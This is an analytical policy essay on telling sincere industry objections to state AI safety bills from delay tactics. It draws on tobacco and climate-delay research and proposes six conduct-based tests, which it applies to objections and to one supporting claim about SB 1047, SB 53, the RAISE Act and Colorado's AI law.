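Yew and Judge argue that companies use the nascent-science argument to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They do not say that the companies' safety work is ineffective, and they note that whether an argument is a pretext can depend on the speaker's intentions.

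### What research on delay and capture can show

Researchers know most about the tobacco industry. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) analysed 65 papers on how tobacco companies fought taxes and marketing rules. The companies first tried to defeat a policy, then to delay or weaken it if they couldn't. They exaggerated its costs to the economy and played down its benefits, often through allied groups. They commonly argued that the policy would destroy jobs, that the evidence for it was poor and that compliance would be expensive.

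Many sincere opponents of regulation make the same arguments as the tobacco companies did. Researchers could infer the tobacco companies' motives because litigation had forced the companies to disclose more than 14 million internal documents. In one of them, British American Tobacco advised using trade-law arguments to lobby governments even when these were "not conclusive in themselves". No comparable archive from AI trade associations is public, so a reader who recognises a tobacco argument in an AI letter can't infer the same motive from the resemblance.

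In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) used material closer to an association's letter, including written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature between 2013 and 2018. They identified twelve arguments that accept climate change but discourage action, and sorted them into four groups: passing responsibility to others, promoting measures too weak to matter, emphasizing the costs of action, and suggesting that action is impossible.

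Objections to AI bills fit these groups easily. Arguments that Congress or the user should be responsible belong in the first group, and proposals to rely on voluntary commitments belong in the second. Warnings about startups emphasise costs. CalChamber (2024) told its members in April that the safety assessment SB 1047 required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain", which sounds like the last group. Yet part of that objection was right, and legislators changed the bill to meet it. Lamb and colleagues say such arguments often contain partial truths and may be sincere, but become delay when they "misrepresent rather than clarify", create conflict or make action seem impossible.

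*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Under this definition, lobbying that leads to a better law is not capture, and neither is a bad law that industry did not cause. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen described industry setting the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. These are informed opinions, and none of the interviewees spoke for the industry.

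Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted industry tactics into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They also found recurring arguments, such as "regulation stifles innovation", which appeared in 16 articles. Their category "inconsistent rules" covers complaints that regulation is unclear or fragmented. The coalition's complaint that "hazardous capability" was too vague would fit this category, even though it was a fair criticism of SB 1047. Birhane and colleagues made no claim about whether the tactics had changed any law.

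Their method also shows how hard such labelling is. Two people read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, they had none in common. They settled the differences by discussion.

Conduct that is rare among groups open to compromise is better evidence of what a group wants than an argument that most opponents make. Suppose that of 100 groups opposing a bill, 50 would accept a repaired version and 50 want no bill at all. If 30 of the first 50 and 45 of the second write that the evidence is too thin, then 45 of the 75 groups making that argument want no bill, which is 60 per cent, up only slightly from 50. If 5 of the first 50 and 20 of the second keep objecting to a clause after legislators have deleted it, then 20 of those 25 groups want no bill, which is 80 per cent.

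### The six tests and the questions for witnesses

The six tests below concentrate on conduct. Each comes with a question for a witness, which a committee can also send in writing.

One test is whether the group names the text at fault. Chamber of Progress (2024) began its letter on SB 1047 by predicting that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation", which no amendment could answer. The group also objected to the bill's special treatment of derivative models, which an amendment could have changed. A reader should therefore judge each objection in a letter separately. The question for the witness is "Which words in the current version cause this problem, and what would they make a company do?" Asking about the current version matters because objections can be out of date. CCIA was still criticising a clause of the RAISE Act seven months after the sponsors had removed it.

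**Does the group offer replacement text that keeps the duty?** Precise replacement text can still leave companies with nothing to comply with. Ulucanlar and colleagues report that in Uzbekistan in 1994, British American Tobacco got a planned tobacco law replaced with a voluntary advertising code. A committee can ask, "What wording do you propose, and what would it require a company to do that it doesn't do today?" The coalition's suggestion that SB 53 protect a "covered person" from retaliation passes this test because the term could have included contractors as well as employees. An objection that points to existing promises does not pass, such as the August 2024 floor alert against SB 1047, published by CCIA (2024), which cited the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House a year earlier.

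**Does the group say what would change its position, and did the position change?** Legislators can ask the witness, "If we made every change in your letter, what position would you register?" If the group answers in writing before the vote, readers can compare that answer with its next letter. Anthropic passed this test on SB 1047 even though it had also used the nascent-science argument that summer, so that argument alone doesn't show that a group can't be satisfied. A group may drop a particular complaint without changing its overall position, or the reverse, so it helps to record both.

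One test of an objection is whether it is consistent with the association's positions on other bills and with what its members do. The question to ask the association is "Which of your members already do this, and where have you accepted the same duty?" The check should include allied groups, because associations may not be the only ones delivering the message. In 1989 Philip Morris planned to "talk in a variety of voices", including those of scientists and smokers, so that the same message would seem to come from many people. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains that companies helped to shape a federal approach based on their own expertise and then fought even SB 1047's narrow requirements. Those positions can be consistent, since a company can support voluntary testing and oppose fines for failing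 to test. An association contradicts itself when it calls a task impossible that its members already perform.

**Does the group make a prediction that someone can check?** A committee can ask what it should expect to see, and by what date, if the group is right. Tobacco companies warned of lost jobs and tax revenue and more smuggling, often without figures that anyone could later check. BSA's prediction that companies would report too many incidents under SB 53 is more useful because California's first summary of incident reports may help to test it, although legislators have since narrowed the definition that BSA criticised. A prediction that proves wrong still passes this test, because others could check it.

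**Does a request for extra time come with a task and a date?** Ulucanlar and colleagues found that tobacco companies had delayed large health warnings in Canada for 11 months by invoking trade agreements. Wei and colleagues describe procedural obstruction, in which a company intentionally slows officials down, for example by repeatedly stalling a committee that sets standards. They recommended no remedy. A legislator can at least ask what will be finished, who will finish it, by what date, and whether the duty should start then even if it isn't finished. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Governor Newsom in August 2024 that SB 1047's requirements were "premature". The obvious reply is to ask when they would no longer be premature. A group that asks for no extra time should get no score on this test.

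### Five objections scored

The table scores five objections that earlier sections checked. The CalChamber coalition complained that SB 1047 required a safety finding before training, and predicted that the bill's compute threshold would soon be obsolete. CCIA complained that the RAISE Act made developers answer for harm by third parties. The 2024 coalition asked California to wait for federal standards, and TechNet and two Colorado groups asked for SB 24-205 to be postponed.

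| | Safety finding before training | Obsolete threshold | Third-party liability | Wait for federal standards | Postpone Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it correct?** | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Names the text at fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Offers text that keeps the duty | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| States terms and changes position | No | No | No | No | Partly |
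| Consistent | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Makes a checkable prediction | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Ties extra time to a task and date | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Task only | Date only |

Several of these scores are debatable. The training complaint gets "no" for position because the coalition stayed opposed, although it acknowledged the change. It gets only "partial" for consistency because the coalition undermined its own catch-22 argument in its May letter.

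CalChamber's coalition made a clear prediction about the threshold, with a date. A year later, it took an inconsistent position when it objected to letting the attorney general update SB 53's definitions. One of its reasons, that the Legislature shouldn't give away its authority, would apply to any agency. If no agency may change the number, only a new bill can, and a fixed number goes out of date because new bills are slow.

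CCIA does best on consistency because it had made the same argument in Connecticut in 2024. It gets partial credit for replacement text because New York could have adapted the Utah wording that CCIA recommended in Connecticut. It loses the point on position because it kept repeating the complaint after the sponsors had narrowed the liability rule. CCIA also warned that open-source developers "cannot function" without liability limits, but it offered no way to measure whether they were functioning.

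The objection that a state should wait for federal standards looks most like a delay. NIST, the agency the coalition had named, published guidance in July 2024, and the August floor alert cited it while still arguing for federal action. NIST's work was not complete, so the coalition could say the wait wasn't over. But without an agreed end point, the coalition could use any progress by NIST as another reason for the state to hold off.

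The Colorado request included a new date, 1 February 2027, but the extra year was for rewriting the law, and the two sides had not agreed on what the rewrite should achieve. One of the three groups, the Colorado Technology Association, supported the replacement in 2026, so the score for position is partial. TechNet loses the point on consistency because it later cited Colorado's delay as a warning to New York.

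Adding up the scores would be a mistake because it would give naming a clause, which takes an association's lawyer a few minutes, the same weight as offering text that keeps a duty, which may cost its members money. It is also worth having two people score a letter separately and discuss the differences, because careful readers often disagree, as the annotators did in the study by Birhane and colleagues.

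The scores are most useful when combined with a judgment of whether the objection is correct. If it is correct and the group scores well, legislators can fix the text and reasonably expect the group to respond. If it is correct and the group scores badly, they should still fix the text, but further concessions to win the group's support would not be worthwhile. If the objection is wrong and the group scores well, showing its staff the relevant clause may be enough. If the objection is wrong and the group scores badly and wants more time, the committee has little reason to grant it.

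### Where the tests mislead

A group that opposes a bill on principle will fail the test about changing position. Failure means that concessions probably won't win the group over, and it is not evidence of bad faith. After the legislature passed SB 1047, CalChamber (2024) told Newsom that "there was no fixing this bill". No amendment could have met the coalition's two basic objections, to state regulation and to regulating the technology itself. A witness who says at the first hearing that no amendment would be enough is more helpful than one who lists fourteen fixes and still opposes the bill after most are made.

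A letter's conciliatory wording can hide opposition on principle. The coalition's letters of March and May 2024 both opened with the assurance that the signatories "share your goal" of safe AI, followed by the claim that the issue belonged at the federal level. That claim suggests there may be little to negotiate, although the opening sounds like an offer to do so.

The opposite error is to trust a group because its drafting is good. The Colorado redline marked the exact words to change, supplied new ones, gave reasons and proposed a date, so a scorer who looked only at the drafting would have rated it highly. But its edits would have left the general duty of care with little effect. A scorer can avoid this error by using the second half of the test on replacement text and asking what a company would still have to do. Applying the old and new wording to one example, such as the tool that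 ranks job applicants, usually answers that.

A careful objection can also lead to a bad amendment. BSA's clerical-error complaint about SB 53 was specific and correct, but legislators responded with an amendment that went far beyond BSA's example. A score for BSA's letter should reflect what BSA asked for, with the outcome recorded in a separate column.

Groups with lawyers can also get good scores more easily. A startup founder or a parent may describe a real problem without being able to name or redraft the clause that causes it. Tran and colleagues found that, in federal comments of the same length, individuals cited 38 per cent fewer sources than businesses, which suggests a similar gap in resources. Associations with offices in several states don't need help finding the clause, but committee staff can reduce the unfairness to other witnesses by finding it themselves and asking the witness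 to confirm it.

An association can change its argument without trying to delay a bill. BSA's response to Connecticut's SB 2 changed mainly because the bill changed. The consistency test works only if the reader compares the bills' texts as well as the letters.

### The same tests applied to a claim for a bill

People who support a bill can also obstruct progress. Stern (2020) argues in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, a reply to Lamb and colleagues, that advocates of climate action can delay it, for instance by insisting on transformational change and rejecting smaller steps. The nearest example in state AI policy may be the Colorado AFL-CIO, which opposed SB 24-205 because it was too weak. Its criticisms were detailed and some proved well founded, but a reader who applied the tests only to industry would not have asked what text would have won its support.

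The tests are better tried on a claim in favour of SB 1047. In 2024, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill's requirements "are not onerous", to correct what they called misconceptions. Staff are not lobbyists, but they were defending the bill, and supporters could quote them.

Their first reason was that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, a limit that only legislators could change. This was true, and it addressed the fear that the bill would burden every startup. But "onerous" describes how heavy the duties are, and the limit affected only how many companies would have them. A developer could reasonably have called the requirements onerous, because at that point the bill still required a certification under penalty of perjury and made developers specify detailed tests before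 they had a model to test.

Staff pass the test on naming text, since they cited the definition of a covered model. For a claim in a bill's favour, the test on replacement text becomes whether the bill itself contains the assurance. The bill contained the cost limit, but it did not limit what a covered developer would have to spend on compliance. Staff partly showed what would change their view, because the same analysis listed provisions that needed refinement, including enforcement and whistleblower protection. They were also only partly consistent, because that list fits poorly with their broad assurance.

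The claim does worst on the prediction test because "not onerous" comes with no number of employees, hours or dollars, so nobody could have proved it wrong even if Newsom had signed the bill. CCIA's warning that open-source developers "cannot function" has the same weakness. The test on extra time does not apply, since staff were not asking for any.

A legislator could have asked both sides a better question: "How many people would a developer need to comply with this bill in its first year, and which of its duties would take most of their time?" An association could have collected estimates from its members, and the bill's sponsors could have asked a developer that already published a safety policy. If the two estimates were far apart, the duty with the largest gap would have been a sensible one for the committee to examine and redraft first.
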